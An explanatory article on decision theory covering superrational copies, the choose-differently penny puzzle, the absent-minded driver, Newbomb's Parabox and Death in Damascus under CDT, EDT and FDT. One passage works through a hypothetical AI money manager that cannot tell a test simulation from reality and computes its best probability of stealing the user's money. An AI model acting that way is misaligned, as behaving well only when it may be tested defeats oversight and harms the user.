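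CDT and EDT disagree less here than in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where their agents strictly prefer opposite acts. Both players in this game have the same payoff, so by the theorem about taxis, a CDT agent has no reason to abandon the superrational strategy while the other player keeps to it, though CDT gives the agent no reason to adopt that strategy in the first place.

### The puzzle of the two pennies

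The LessWrong post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* uses the choose-differently game to raise a difficulty for superrationality. It compares two games played with pennies against an exact copy. In both, each player chooses heads or tails. Each player gets one point if they choose the same in the matching game, or if they choose differently in the other game.

The matching game is easy for a copy. It knows that the other copy will do whatever it does, so it can pick heads for a reason as trivial as alphabetical order and win. In the choose-differently game, it can do no better than toss a coin, which earns half a point on average. If both copies use the same toss, they choose the same side and get nothing.

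Yet renaming one player's options turns one game into the other. The table shows the matching game, with new names for Player 2's options in brackets.

| | Player 2 picks heads (new name: tails) | Player 2 picks tails (new name: heads) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Renaming the options turns a game that the players win by choosing the same option into one they win by choosing differently, without changing the payoffs. If the names don't matter, a player should be able to expect to do equally well in both games. But copies can win the first every time and the second at most half the time.

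### Why game theorists count them as one game

Game theorists usually regard such names as arbitrary. They call two games isomorphic if they differ only in how the players and their strategies are labelled. This is the strict sense of the term, which Ham (2013) uses in *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general method for selecting one equilibrium when a game has several. They made it invariant under isomorphism, so if relabelling turns one game into another, the same relabelling must turn the first game's solution into the second's. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this requirement is meant to keep solutions from depending on arbitrary labels.

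The penny games pass this test, at least for their equilibria. The matching game has three: both players pick heads, both pick tails, or both toss fair coins. Swapping the names of Player 2's options turns the first two into the mismatched equilibria of the choose-differently game and leaves the third unchanged. The payoffs at each equilibrium stay the same.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, give a reason for ignoring strategy names. They imagine a player who asks a game theorist for advice about an unfamiliar game. The adviser draws a payoff table and calls one strategy A. Another adviser, helping the opponent, may have called that strategy B, so "play A" means nothing outside the first adviser's table. If only the names distinguish two strategies, the adviser should recommend them with equal probability.

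This applies to the matching game too. In one of their examples, four players must all choose the same one of four lookalike objects to win $12 each. The advisers can only recommend choosing at random, and the players succeed one time in 64. By the same reasoning, two strangers with no common names for the sides of a penny can expect to win either penny game half the time, so the orthodox view gives the two games the same value. Copies with private coins also win the choose-differently game half the time, but copies win the matching game more often than that.

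Copies do better than players who share only their reasoning, because copies also share labels. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players each choose a colour. They get 12 points each for matching on yellow, blue or green, 10 each for matching on red, and nothing otherwise. Players who can't tell the three better colours apart would average only 4 points by choosing among them at random, so they should choose red. Copies who see the same colour names can both choose blue, the first of the three alphabetically, and get 12 each.

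Names can matter in orthodox theory as well. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics allow a game to have a frame, meaning labels or other features that all the players can observe. Players may know that they all find heads more prominent than tails. Copies differ from other players in that they are certain to have the same names and to find the same ones prominent.

### Replies to the puzzle

One commenter on the post objected that two games are equivalent only if the renaming preserves all the structure that matters, and this one evidently doesn't. The author answered that the commenter had described the anomaly without explaining it, and could have given the same reply if the post had claimed that the right move in a prisoner's dilemma depends on sunspots. The commenter then suggested fixing the problem by recording which option is called heads and which is called tails as part of the game itself. Anyone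 who renamed the options would then have to carry this record along.

Another commenter pointed to the players' physical make-up, which game theorists can usually ignore because a game is a very abstract description of a situation. With copies, it matters whether the players and their surroundings are exactly alike as far as the players can tell. Choosing differently is hard if they are, but easy if the players can see that they have different numbers. The author agreed but pointed out that exact likeness is also what guarantees that twins in the prisoner's dilemma act alike. If the twins can see their own numbers, they could respond to them too, and then they are no longer guaranteed to both cooperate.

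This is a good answer, because a defender of superrationality can't rely on the twins being exactly alike to secure cooperation and then ignore it when it causes trouble. But the defender doesn't have to give up cooperation between numbered twins. As the previous section showed, an agent who chooses a whole policy can decide to cooperate whichever number it gets in one game, and to choose differently depending on its number in another. The twins are then alike in that they choose the same policy.

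A third commenter, who worked on distributed computing, didn't see why anyone would expect the two games to be equivalent. Distributed computing, the study of how separate processors work together, treats agreement and symmetry breaking as distinct tasks. Agreement requires processors to settle on the same value, while symmetry breaking requires processors that start out alike to end up acting differently. If two processors run the same program and can't communicate, agreement is trivial but symmetry breaking is not. The tasks also aren't equivalent in many settings where processors do communicate.

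The author doubted that communication would help exact copies, since each could predict the message it was about to receive by asking what it would send. The commenter replied that other differences can distinguish the copies. If three processors stand in a line, for instance, the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each. The author thought this described a realistic case, not the perfect symmetry of the puzzle. The author is right about copies without private coins, because they send identical messages and so remain identical. Copies with private coins can get different results and send them to each other, which can raise their chance of winning above one half.

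The distinction between the two tasks explains why copies find one game easy and the other hard, but it does not by itself answer the author's complaint about a principle of game theory. The distinction relies on defining agreement as having the same output. A programmer takes for granted that "the same output" has a meaning, but someone who holds that names are arbitrary can't start with that assumption.

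A fourth commenter questioned whether the games look alike to a superrational player. Leaving randomness aside, such a player sees two possible outcomes in each game. Both are worth one point in the matching game and nothing in the choose-differently game. The games seem the same only to someone who asks what would happen if one copy said heads and the other said tails, which can't occur. The author replied that one can fill in those cells of the table without supposing that those outcomes can occur. The author found it interesting that superrational players distinguish between games that classical theorists treat as one, and thought people's intuitions did not yet reflect this.

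### What the puzzle establishes

The author thought that copies reason correctly in both games, and offered the puzzle as a warning about what to expect from decision theories built on logical correlation. People had hoped that players who know each other to be rational would be sure to reach good outcomes, and that such theories would lead to a neater game theory than the classical one. The author found the result less neat, because changing the labels can change the outcome under these theories but not in classical game theory.

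That conclusion holds if a game consists only of players, options and payoffs. It is less damaging if the game's description also includes the names that the players share, as the first commenter proposed. The definitions that Tewolde and colleagues use show what difference this makes. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its players and their actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Strategies respect a symmetry if the relabelling leaves them unchanged as well. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries, but respecting them can lower the players' payoffs. The table gives the best chance of winning at an equilibrium of each penny game, depending on which symmetries the players must respect.

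| Symmetries that the strategies must respect | Matching game | Choose-differently game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Swapping the players | 1 | ½ |
| Swapping the players, and swapping heads with tails for both | ½ | ½ |

With no symmetries, each player can take a different role, and they can win both games every time. If only the players may be swapped, they must use the same strategy, with heads and tails meaning the same thing to both. This allows both to pick heads but rules out a plan in which one picks heads and the other tails. If heads and tails may be swapped as well, each player must pick them with equal probability, so the players can't win either game more than half the time.

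Copies with private coins belong in the middle row, and strangers without common names in the bottom one. The difference between the games therefore appears in ordinary game theory too, once the players share names and have to play alike. Superrationality adds the claim that players who reason alike are in that position. This is true of exact copies, so a theory that gave both games the same value for them would be wrong about at least one of the games.

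The puzzle shows that the payoff table leaves out something that copies need to know. It also makes decision theories harder to compare, because a critic who says that a theory gives different answers to the same problem must first say what makes two problems the same. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) raises the same question. It gives a recipe for constructing a problem case for any decision theory, and considers a reply that depends on when two decision problems are equivalent. Accepting that reply would also affect how one compares theories on familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem.

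### Leslie's double and the two sides of a room

Whether two copies make "the same choice" can depend on how we describe their movements. In the thought experiment behind Leslie's term "quasi-causing", Leslie crosses a plain and comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes a hand against it and feels flesh, because the universe is symmetrical and he is touching the hand of his double, a perfect replica with left and right reversed.

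Suppose Leslie faces east, so north is on his left. If he steps to his left, he moves north. His double faces west and, because he is reversed, steps to his own right, which is also north. Although one has stepped left and the other right, they have ended up on the same side.

If Leslie faces an ordinary copy of himself instead of a reflected double, the same movement puts them on opposite sides. When both step to their left, Leslie moves north because he is facing east, and the copy moves south because he is facing west.

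Omega could use this to build a choose-differently game that copies win every time. It puts two ordinary copies face to face in a room that looks the same from either end, and pays them if they move to opposite sides. Each steps to its own left, which puts them on opposite sides, so they win without numbers or coins. Leslie and his reflected double would always lose this game, but they would always win if Omega paid them for moving to the same side.

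This is consistent with the proof that deterministic copies always match. The proof shows that both copies produce the same output, here "step left", but the same output can have different effects. Turning one copy round reverses the direction in which it steps, which is the physical equivalent of renaming one player's options.

Treutlein and colleagues mention robots that must swerve left or right to avoid a collision. Two robots that meet head-on pass safely if each swerves to its own left, because they then move to opposite sides of the road. This makes it a matching game when the options are each robot's own left and right, so two robots with the same habit avoid each other. Robots from separate training runs may have learned different habits, and they crash half the time.

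The same thing can happen to the four players who had to choose the same object. Suppose they are copies, one on each side of a square table, with the four objects at its corners. If each takes the object at the far left from its own seat, they take four different objects. They never win the $12 prize for agreeing, though they would always win a prize for all choosing differently.

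## One person who is asked twice and forgets

The same difficulty can arise for one ordinary person. In an online discussion that began with a story about Omega and a bomb, a commenter proposed a version with no copying and no prediction. You wake in a room with two buttons, press one and go back to sleep. While you sleep, the experimenter gives you a drug that makes you forget having woken. You wake again, unable to tell whether this is the first time or the second, and press a button. You win $100 if you pressed a different button each time, and nothing otherwise.

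Both awakenings give you the same input, so the mathematics is the same as for two copies without numbers. Any fixed rule loses because it makes you press the same button both times. If you instead press left with probability p, deciding afresh each time, you win with probability 2p(1 − p). The maximum is one half, which you reach by tossing a fair coin.

As with the copies, the two tosses must be independent. If a drug returned your brain exactly to its earlier state, a choice made on a whim might come out the same both times. A single toss before the experiment starts doesn't help, because the result is still either "always left" or "always right", and both lose.

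Unlike two copies in separate rooms, you can leave yourself a message. If you can scratch the wall, you can win every time with this plan: if there is no scratch, make one and press left; if there is a scratch, press right. The scratch distinguishes the two awakenings, as the numbers did for the numbered copies. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, rule out such aids to study the effects of forgetting alone.

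### When forgetting makes a coin useful

Game theorists say that an agent has imperfect recall if she loses information she once had. Piccione and Rubinstein use "absentmindedness" for the kind in which the agent may pass through two points in succession without being able to tell them apart. The person with the buttons is absentminded. Someone who forgets which message she received in the morning, but knows that it is now the afternoon, has imperfect recall without being absentminded.

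John Isbell showed in 1957 that randomizing can be strictly better than every fixed rule only if the agent is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse, that any situation with absentmindedness can be given payoffs that make randomizing strictly better. They pick a course of events in which the agent does two different things at points she can't tell apart, and they pay her 1 for that course and 0 for every other. No fixed rule can earn the 1, but a random one sometimes will. This is a choose-differently game in which only one order of the two choices wins.

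### The driver who can't tell the junctions apart

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example also requires two different choices in a particular order. A man in a bar is planning his late-night drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, the second leads home, worth 4, and passing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on the *absent minded driver dilemma*, there is no outside Omega, and any problem the agent meets is "strictly of its own making".

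Let p be the probability that he continues at each junction. He gets home if he continues and then exits, with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always exiting is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 1.25. The slope of the formula is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. With that plan, he gets home two times in nine, spends the night at the motel four times in nine, and takes the disastrous exit three times in nine.

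If the motel were worth nothing, the formula would be 4p(1 − p) and a fair coin would be best, as it is for the person with the buttons. He leans towards continuing only because the motel is better than the disastrous area.

### Second thoughts at the junction

Suppose first that the driver has no coin. His best plan is to continue at every junction, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him past both. Exiting would give him 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an average of 2, so he wants to exit. Yet his preferences haven't changed since he left the bar, and he has learned nothing, since he already knew that he would reach a junction. If he then realizes that he would also have exited at the first junction, he concludes that he must be there now and should continue after all.

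A coin doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three. When he is at a junction, the probability that it is the first is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he now considers a new probability q of continuing, to use here and at any later junction. Its value is

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

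The first bracket is the value of the whole trip, and the second is the value of choosing at the second junction. His plan (q = 2/3) is worth 1.6, but q = 1/3 is worth 1.8, so he wants to halve his probability of continuing.

If he had been following q = 1/3 all along, he would be at the first junction with probability 3/4, and the same calculation would give q = 1/2. Further revisions settle at q = 4/9, an exit probability of 5/9. This is the only plan he would never want to revise in this way. But judged from the bar, it is worth only 32/27 (about 1.19), less than he would get from a fair coin.

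This reasoning is flawed because it applies q to this junction and later ones but not to earlier ones. The driver assigns a probability of 2/5 to being at the second junction because he assumes that he followed the old plan at the first, even though he would have had the same second thoughts there. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that in Leonard Savage's standard theory of decision, the possible states of the world don't depend on what the agent does, whereas "being at the second intersection" does.

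### Changing one choice at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there, even though he knows that he reasons the same way at both. He should therefore hold his choice at the other junction fixed and ask whether he would gain by changing his choice at this one.

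With a belief of 3/5 that he is at the first junction, and a probability of 2/3 of continuing at the other, the two options are worth

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. No other plan passes this test. For instance, if a driver plans to exit with probability 5/9, continuing is worth about 2.15 to him and exiting only about 1.23.

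This agreement with the original plan has a general explanation. For any p, the expected payoff at a junction is (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for continuing and 4p/(1 + p) for exiting. Multiplying the difference by 1 + p, the average number of junctions he reaches, gives 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the formula he used at the bar. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same relation holds in every game with a single forgetful player.

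The trip is worth 4/3 at the bar but 1.6 at a junction, because trips that pass two junctions count twice there, and these are the trips that pay. As Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed, the driver would accept 4/3 as a fair price for calling off the trip before it began, but refuse it at the first exit he reached. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) conclude more generally that an absentminded person's probabilities may change even when no new information arrives.

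Unlike a CDT driver, an EDT driver takes her choice now as evidence of what she does at the other junction. Tewolde and colleagues pair each theory with its own way of forming beliefs. The CDT agent counts visits to junctions, as in the calculation above. The EDT agent counts trips, so her calculation at a junction is again 4p − 3p². Under either pairing, an agent following the best advance plan has no wish to change it. An EDT driver who counted visits instead would depart from that plan, because she would give too much weight to the longer trips and continue with a probability of about 0.53.

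### Who remains unconvinced

Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper already contained the calculation that gives 1.6, and they thanked Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping them develop it. They also proved that the best plan always passes the test. But in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), their reply to a set of papers about the driver, they wrote that they were "still confused about its resolution".

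They accept that a driver might regard his other choice as fixed, but see no reason why he must treat a change of mind now as a single exception when he will face identical circumstances later. They also think the paradox is strongest when the driver has no random device. Both fixed plans then fail the test of Aumann and colleagues, so it doesn't help him. If he plans to continue, exiting is worth 2 and continuing 1. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first junction, where continuing is worth 4 and exiting nothing.

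Other contributors disagreed about which assumptions to make. Barton Lipman described an approach in which the driver expects whatever rule he adopts now to hold from then on, which leads him to exit with probability 5/9. Lipman denied that there is one true way to model a forgetful agent's perceptions. Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, equally likely to act first, who take each other's behaviour as given. If they behave alike, the only equilibrium is to exit with probability 1/3. In another equilibrium, one always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because the one who continues goes first half the time. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that the original driver can't achieve this.

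None of this changes which plan is best at the bar, and Piccione and Rubinstein say that committing to that plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour. The dispute is over what justifies following the plan if the driver reconsiders on the road. Aumann and colleagues concede that he can coordinate his two choices only at the planning stage. UDT1.1 avoids the dispute because its agents choose a policy as if they were still at the bar.

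### Forgetting, copying and playing alike

Isbell suggested in 1957 that one could think of a forgetful agent as an organisation whose members share the same interests and instructions. Tewolde and colleagues make this connection precise in their 2025 paper on symmetry. They argue against a sharp distinction between being absentminded, being several copies of one agent, and being one of several players who must use the same strategy in a symmetric game.

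They illustrate this with an AI agent that manages a user's money. It gets 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the agent in a simulation, and if it steals there, the user never gives it the money and it gets 0. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality. If it steals with probability p each time, it can expect

(1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p) = 1 + p − 2p²

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. This is the driver's problem with a less valuable home. The agent must "continue" by investing in the simulation, then "exit" by stealing in reality.

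This becomes a two-player game if one player acts in the simulation and the other in reality. The roles are assigned at random, and neither player learns which one it has. If both must steal with the same probability p, their expected payoff is again 1 + p − 2p². The table applies the same translation to all three games and shows that both conditions matter.

| | Buttons | Driver | Simulated agent |
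|---|---|---|---|
| **Each player knows its role** | $100 | 4 | 3 |
| **Roles are secret, but strategies may differ** | $100 | 2 | 3/2 |
| **Roles are secret and strategies must be the same** | $50 | 4/3 | 9/8 |

The bottom row gives the values for the forgetful person. In the middle row, the button players win every time, because one can always press left and the other right, and it doesn't matter who goes first. In the other two games, order matters, so players with different strategies still fail half the time if they don't know their roles.

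### The difficulty of finding a good strategy

In small games like these, a little calculus is enough to find the best probability. In larger ones, the expected payoff is a polynomial in many probabilities, and its graph can have many peaks. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that any polynomial can be the payoff of some game with a forgetful player, and that deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. A fast method for all such games would therefore also solve many other problems that no one knows how to solve quickly. The problem is NP-hard even if the game lasts at most three moves and the player can't tell any of her decision points apart. If the player has perfect memory, standard methods find her best plan efficiently.

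Finding an equilibrium is easier than finding the best plan. Their 2025 paper shows that finding an approximate equilibrium in which the players of a team respect given symmetries is as hard as a class of problems called CLS, for "continuous local search", which can be solved by repeatedly making small improvements until none is left. Gradient methods work this way, so they are about the best general approach available, barring a major breakthrough. If the players don't have to play alike, one can read through the payoff table and pick the best cell. Having to play alike can therefore make a good strategy harder to find as well as lower its payoff.

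*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends this work to games with several forgetful players. Equilibria remain relatively easy to find for CDT agents but are generally harder to find for EDT agents when there is absentmindedness. The paper raises the question of whether this makes CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power.

But the equilibria that CDT agents find can be much worse. In an example from the 2023 paper, a player chooses among L, C and R without knowing whether she has chosen before. She gets 5 if she picks L, then R, and then X at a later stage. If she ever picks C, she gets nothing. A CDT agent who plans to always pick C, and then X, sees no benefit in changing one choice, because she needs both an L and an R to win the 5. An EDT agent considers changing her whole strategy and prefers to toss a coin between L and R, which is worth 1.25 on average.

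### Why the best shared strategy is an equilibrium

When all players in a symmetric game receive the same payoff, the best strategy for them to share is always a Nash equilibrium. McLennan (1998) applied similar reasoning to voting in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*. A Condorcet jury theorem says that people who want the same outcome but have different information will, on average, decide better by voting than any one of them would alone. The simplest versions assume that everyone votes sincerely, even if someone could help the group by voting otherwise. McLennan showed that versions for strategic voters follow from simple properties of games with a common payoff. If sincere voting does well, the best strategies do at least as well, and those strategies form an equilibrium.

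Emmons and colleagues proved in their taxi theorem that the same is true of any shared strategy that small shared changes can't improve. In their proof, they suppose that two copies share a strategy and that one could raise the payoff by switching to A while the other stayed put. Now let both copies independently replace their usual choice with A one time in a hundred. Exactly one of them switches in 1.98% of plays, and both do in 0.01%. Single replacements raise the payoff on average. Double replacements may lower it, but they are 198 times rarer, and that ratio grows as the copies replace their choice less often. At a low enough rate, the gain outweighs any loss, so the original strategy can't have been the best one to share.

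The reverse isn't true, because a shared equilibrium can be the worst strategy to share. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, both of their taxis must serve the same group. If each tosses a fair coin, neither can do better by changing alone, but any small change they make together is an improvement.

The theorem also does not imply that the best shared strategy is close to the best plan overall. Suppose the forgetful person wakes n times in a room with n buttons and wins only by pressing each button once. If she could tell the awakenings apart, she could assign a different button to each and win every time. Because she can't, her best strategy is to choose at random with equal probabilities. She then wins half the time with two buttons, about 22% of the time with three, and about once in 2,756 attempts with ten.

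In other games, players lose almost nothing by playing alike. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that get 1 if they all choose action a, and very slightly more if exactly one chooses b while the rest choose c. The best shared strategy is for all ten to choose a. To see how often randomizing matters, they generated symmetric games with random common payoffs for two to five players, each with two to five actions. Depending on the size of the game, the best shared strategy they found was randomized in 36% to 60% of cases. In all of these games, the players could have done better by making small changes in different directions.

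## A player who must differ from a prediction

In the games so far, the other player was a copy of you, or you on another occasion. In Newbomb's Parabox, a LessWrong puzzle, the other player is replaced by a prediction of what you will do. An evil Omega has locked you in a box with a bomb and a button. It has already predicted whether you will press the button, but you don't know what it predicted. If you do what it predicted, the bomb will go off in an hour. If you do the opposite, the box will open and you can leave.

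| | Omega predicted "press" | Omega predicted "don't press" |
|---|---|---|
| **You press** | You die | You live |
| **You don't press** | You live | You die |

You survive in the same two cells of the payoff table in which two copies would win the choose-differently game. Omega is still honest about the rules, but it is out of character here, since *My Fundamental Question About Omega* describes it as not malevolent. Some commenters preferred to call the villain a sadistic jailer.

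### The copy inside the forecast

A predictor can find out what you will do by simulating you. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say that such a predictor in effect runs a copy of the agent in its mind before acting. If Omega runs your decision procedure S on your input X, its forecast is S(X). Your choice is also S(X), so the two match and the bomb explodes. The proof that deterministic copies always match applies here, with Omega running one of the copies.

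Omega could predict your choice by other methods. Levinstein and Soares imagine an appointment book that reliably lists where you will be. They argue that its entries still depend on your decision procedure, because the book lists "Damascus" only if your procedure outputs "stay". They contrast this with a predictor in Newcomb's problem who looks only at eye colour. That forecast may match what most people with your eye colour do, but doesn't depend on how you decide.

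The simulated copy believes it is in the box and wants to live as much as you do. Omega wants the forecast to match your choice, and it uses the copy's answer against you. Your interests are therefore opposed to Omega's, unlike those of two copies playing for a prize, who want the same outcome.

In the cooperative game, Omega helped the copies win by numbering them. Here it would give the simulation the same number as you, so the number couldn't tell you apart. A biased coin also hurts you more here than in the cooperative game. Two copies who each pick A with probability 0.7 win that game 42% of the time, but if Omega knows that you will press with probability 0.7, it predicts "press" every time and you survive only 30% of the time. If you press with probability p, and Omega knows p but not how the coin will land, your chance of surviving is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which reaches its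 maximum of 50% only when the coin is fair.

*Being hunted* (Lidbetter, 2015) describes a similar contest between a fugitive and a hunter who searches cities one at a time. If the fugitive chooses among 100 cities at random, the hunter has to search about 50 on average. A hunter who knows the fugitive's preferences can expect to find the fugitive sooner.

### The odds of survival

Let a be Omega's accuracy, the proportion of predictable players whose choices it predicts correctly. A predictable player survives with probability 1 − a. A player who chooses by flipping a fair coin that Omega can't predict survives with probability 1/2, whatever Omega predicted.

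| Omega's accuracy | Predictable player survives | Player with an unforeseeable coin survives |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

The coin therefore adds a − ½ to the chance of survival. Accuracy below one half isn't a serious possibility. As one commenter on the puzzle pointed out, a predictor who did worse than chance would notice and reverse its forecasts.

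The commenters disagreed about what kind of coin Omega couldn't predict. An ordinary coin obeys the laws of motion, so a predictor who knows exactly how you will toss it can work out how it will land. One commenter proposed reading the fourth decimal place of the voltage across a hot resistor, and another wanted a quantum random number generator. If Omega predicts a fair device's results with accuracy c, a player who follows the device survives with probability 1 − c, so the best device is the one Omega predicts least accurately.

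Another commenter hoped to differ from the prediction by thinking alone, reasoning that if Omega is right only 90% of the time, it might do worse against more complicated minds. The player has an hour and could try a new way of generating a random bit every five minutes, and only one of the twelve bits needs to be unpredictable. This works if the player presses the button when an odd number of the bits are 1, provided that the unpredictable bit is fair and independent of the rest. But if Omega runs an exact simulation with the same inputs, it gets the same twelve bits.

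### Contradictory or merely hopeless?

One commenter objected that the story is incompatible with a perfect predictor, since nobody can do the opposite of what a perfect predictor knows they will do. Another replied that the story doesn't require anyone to. Omega has said that the bomb will explode unless a condition is met. If Omega is perfect, the condition will not be met, so its statement amounts to "the bomb will explode". The second commenter found the scenario trivial and pointless but not incoherent.

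The second reading is consistent. If S returns "press", Omega predicts "press", you press, and the bomb explodes. Every statement in the story is then true, including Omega's statement of the rules. The same is true if S returns "don't press". A commenter makes this easier to see with a variant in which you are in a box and will receive a million dollars unless you do the opposite of what Omega predicted. This version does not seem paradoxical, because you would just do as predicted and take the money.

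A contradiction does arise if you learn the forecast in time to defy it. *How Not to Solve Newcomb’s Paradox* (2025) describes a predictor with a perfect record whose latest subject hates artificial intelligence and wants to ruin that record. The subject has installed spyware that will show him the prediction, and he plans to do the opposite. The forecast F is now part of his input, so an accurate predictor needs an F for which

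F = S(X, F)

No forecast F can be correct if the subject sees it and always does the opposite. In the Parabox, the forecast is hidden and the condition is only F = S(X), which always has a solution. The Parabox also includes a joke in which Omega reveals its forecast, telling you that you will blink in exactly five seconds and asking what you will do.

If you decide by tossing a truly random coin, no predictor can be certain what you will do, because nothing settles in advance how the coin will land. We can still suppose that Omega perfectly predicts everything you choose, including whether you choose to toss. But the puzzle has no rule for what Omega does when it foresees a toss. If Omega then guesses an answer, you have an even chance of winning instead of none.

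### The man who met Death in Damascus

Commenters soon recognised the Parabox as a version of Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes their story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

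Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies only if the book correctly names the city where he will be. *Death in Damascus*, an article on LessWrong, suggests imagining that Death has foreseen that the man's decision will take him to a city where a fatal accident will occur.

Levinstein and Soares make Death a perfect predictor and add a small cost. You value your life at $1,000, and it costs $1 to flee to Aleppo. A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed, because her choice doesn't affect it, but she must still estimate where he is. Her best clue is what she expects to do herself. If s is her probability of staying, it is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus, so the options are worth

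Stay: $1,000 × (1 − s)

Flee: $1,000 × s − $1

Suppose she starts out 90% sure that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she leans towards fleeing. But if she is likely to flee, Death has probably gone to Aleppo, so she would rather stay. Neither choice is stable, because each looks worse than the other as soon as she expects to make it.

Many causal decision theorists think she should keep adjusting her expectations, a little at a time, until she has no reason to adjust them further. This happens when both options have the same value, at s = 0.5005. James Joyce says she may then choose either option, while Frank Arntzenius says CDT then determines only what she should believe.

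Death will be in whichever city she chooses. If she acts on her final expectations, she also pays $1 almost half the time to travel to the place where she will die, which Levinstein and Soares find odd. In either city, a CDT agent can truly say that she would have lived had she gone to the other, but they call this "cold comfort" because she knew all along that she would die. *Death in Damascus* exploits the same belief with a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the buyer survives. An agent who gives each city an even chance of being safe values the ticket at $5.50, so she buys it and loses the dollar when she dies.

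An agent who follows EDT stays, because staying and fleeing are both certain evidence of death, valued at $0, and fleeing also costs $1. An agent who follows FDT also stays, but for a different reason. If her decision procedure returned "flee", Death would have predicted that and gone to Aleppo, so she would die $1 poorer. Levinstein and Soares think EDT gets the right answer for the wrong reason, since it counts every correlation between an act and the world, including spurious ones. They admit that FDT still lacks a full account of what would be true if a procedure returned a different output, and of when two procedures are similar enough to count. If Death predicts with an exact copy of the agent's procedure, only the first problem remains.

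If the agent can't avoid matching the prediction, it makes sense to match it where she loses least. Levinstein and Soares give a stronger example, in which the agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501, for a net value of $500.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
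| **Stay in Damascus** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are better than the mountain in every column, so no standard version of CDT permits climbing it. The CDT agent goes to a city and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents compare only the outcomes on the diagonal, where the agent and Death are in the same place, so they climb the mountain and get $500.

### Paying for a coin

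Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) gives the traveller a way to become unpredictable. For a small fee, he can have a merchant toss a truly random coin to decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether the traveller will accept the offer but not how the coin will land.

Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends the coin. Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee f, and let h be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo. The options are worth

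Stay in Damascus: 10h

Go to Aleppo: 10(1 − h)

Buy the coin: 5 − f

The values of the two cities always average 5, so at least one city is worth 5 or more, and the coin is worth less than 5.

EDT takes into account that a traveller who chooses a city for himself will probably meet Death there. If Death's accuracy is a, going directly to either city is worth 10(1 − a), so an EDT agent buys the coin if

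f < 10(a − ½)

Against a perfect predictor, you would pay up to half the value of your life to let a coin choose for you. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, discusses a case with a much weaker predictor. You must drink one of two vials, and an evil genius who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the one she predicted you would choose. You have a 40% chance of living if you choose for yourself, and a 50% chance if you pay a small fee to follow a coin. The improvement is worth a tenth of the value of your life, far more than the fee.

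FDT also recommends the coin. In Levinstein and Soares's version, where life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, an FDT agent values the coin at $499 and any choice that Death can foresee at $0. A CDT agent also values the coin at $499, but she always values at least one of the cities at $500 or more.

### What causal decision theorists reply

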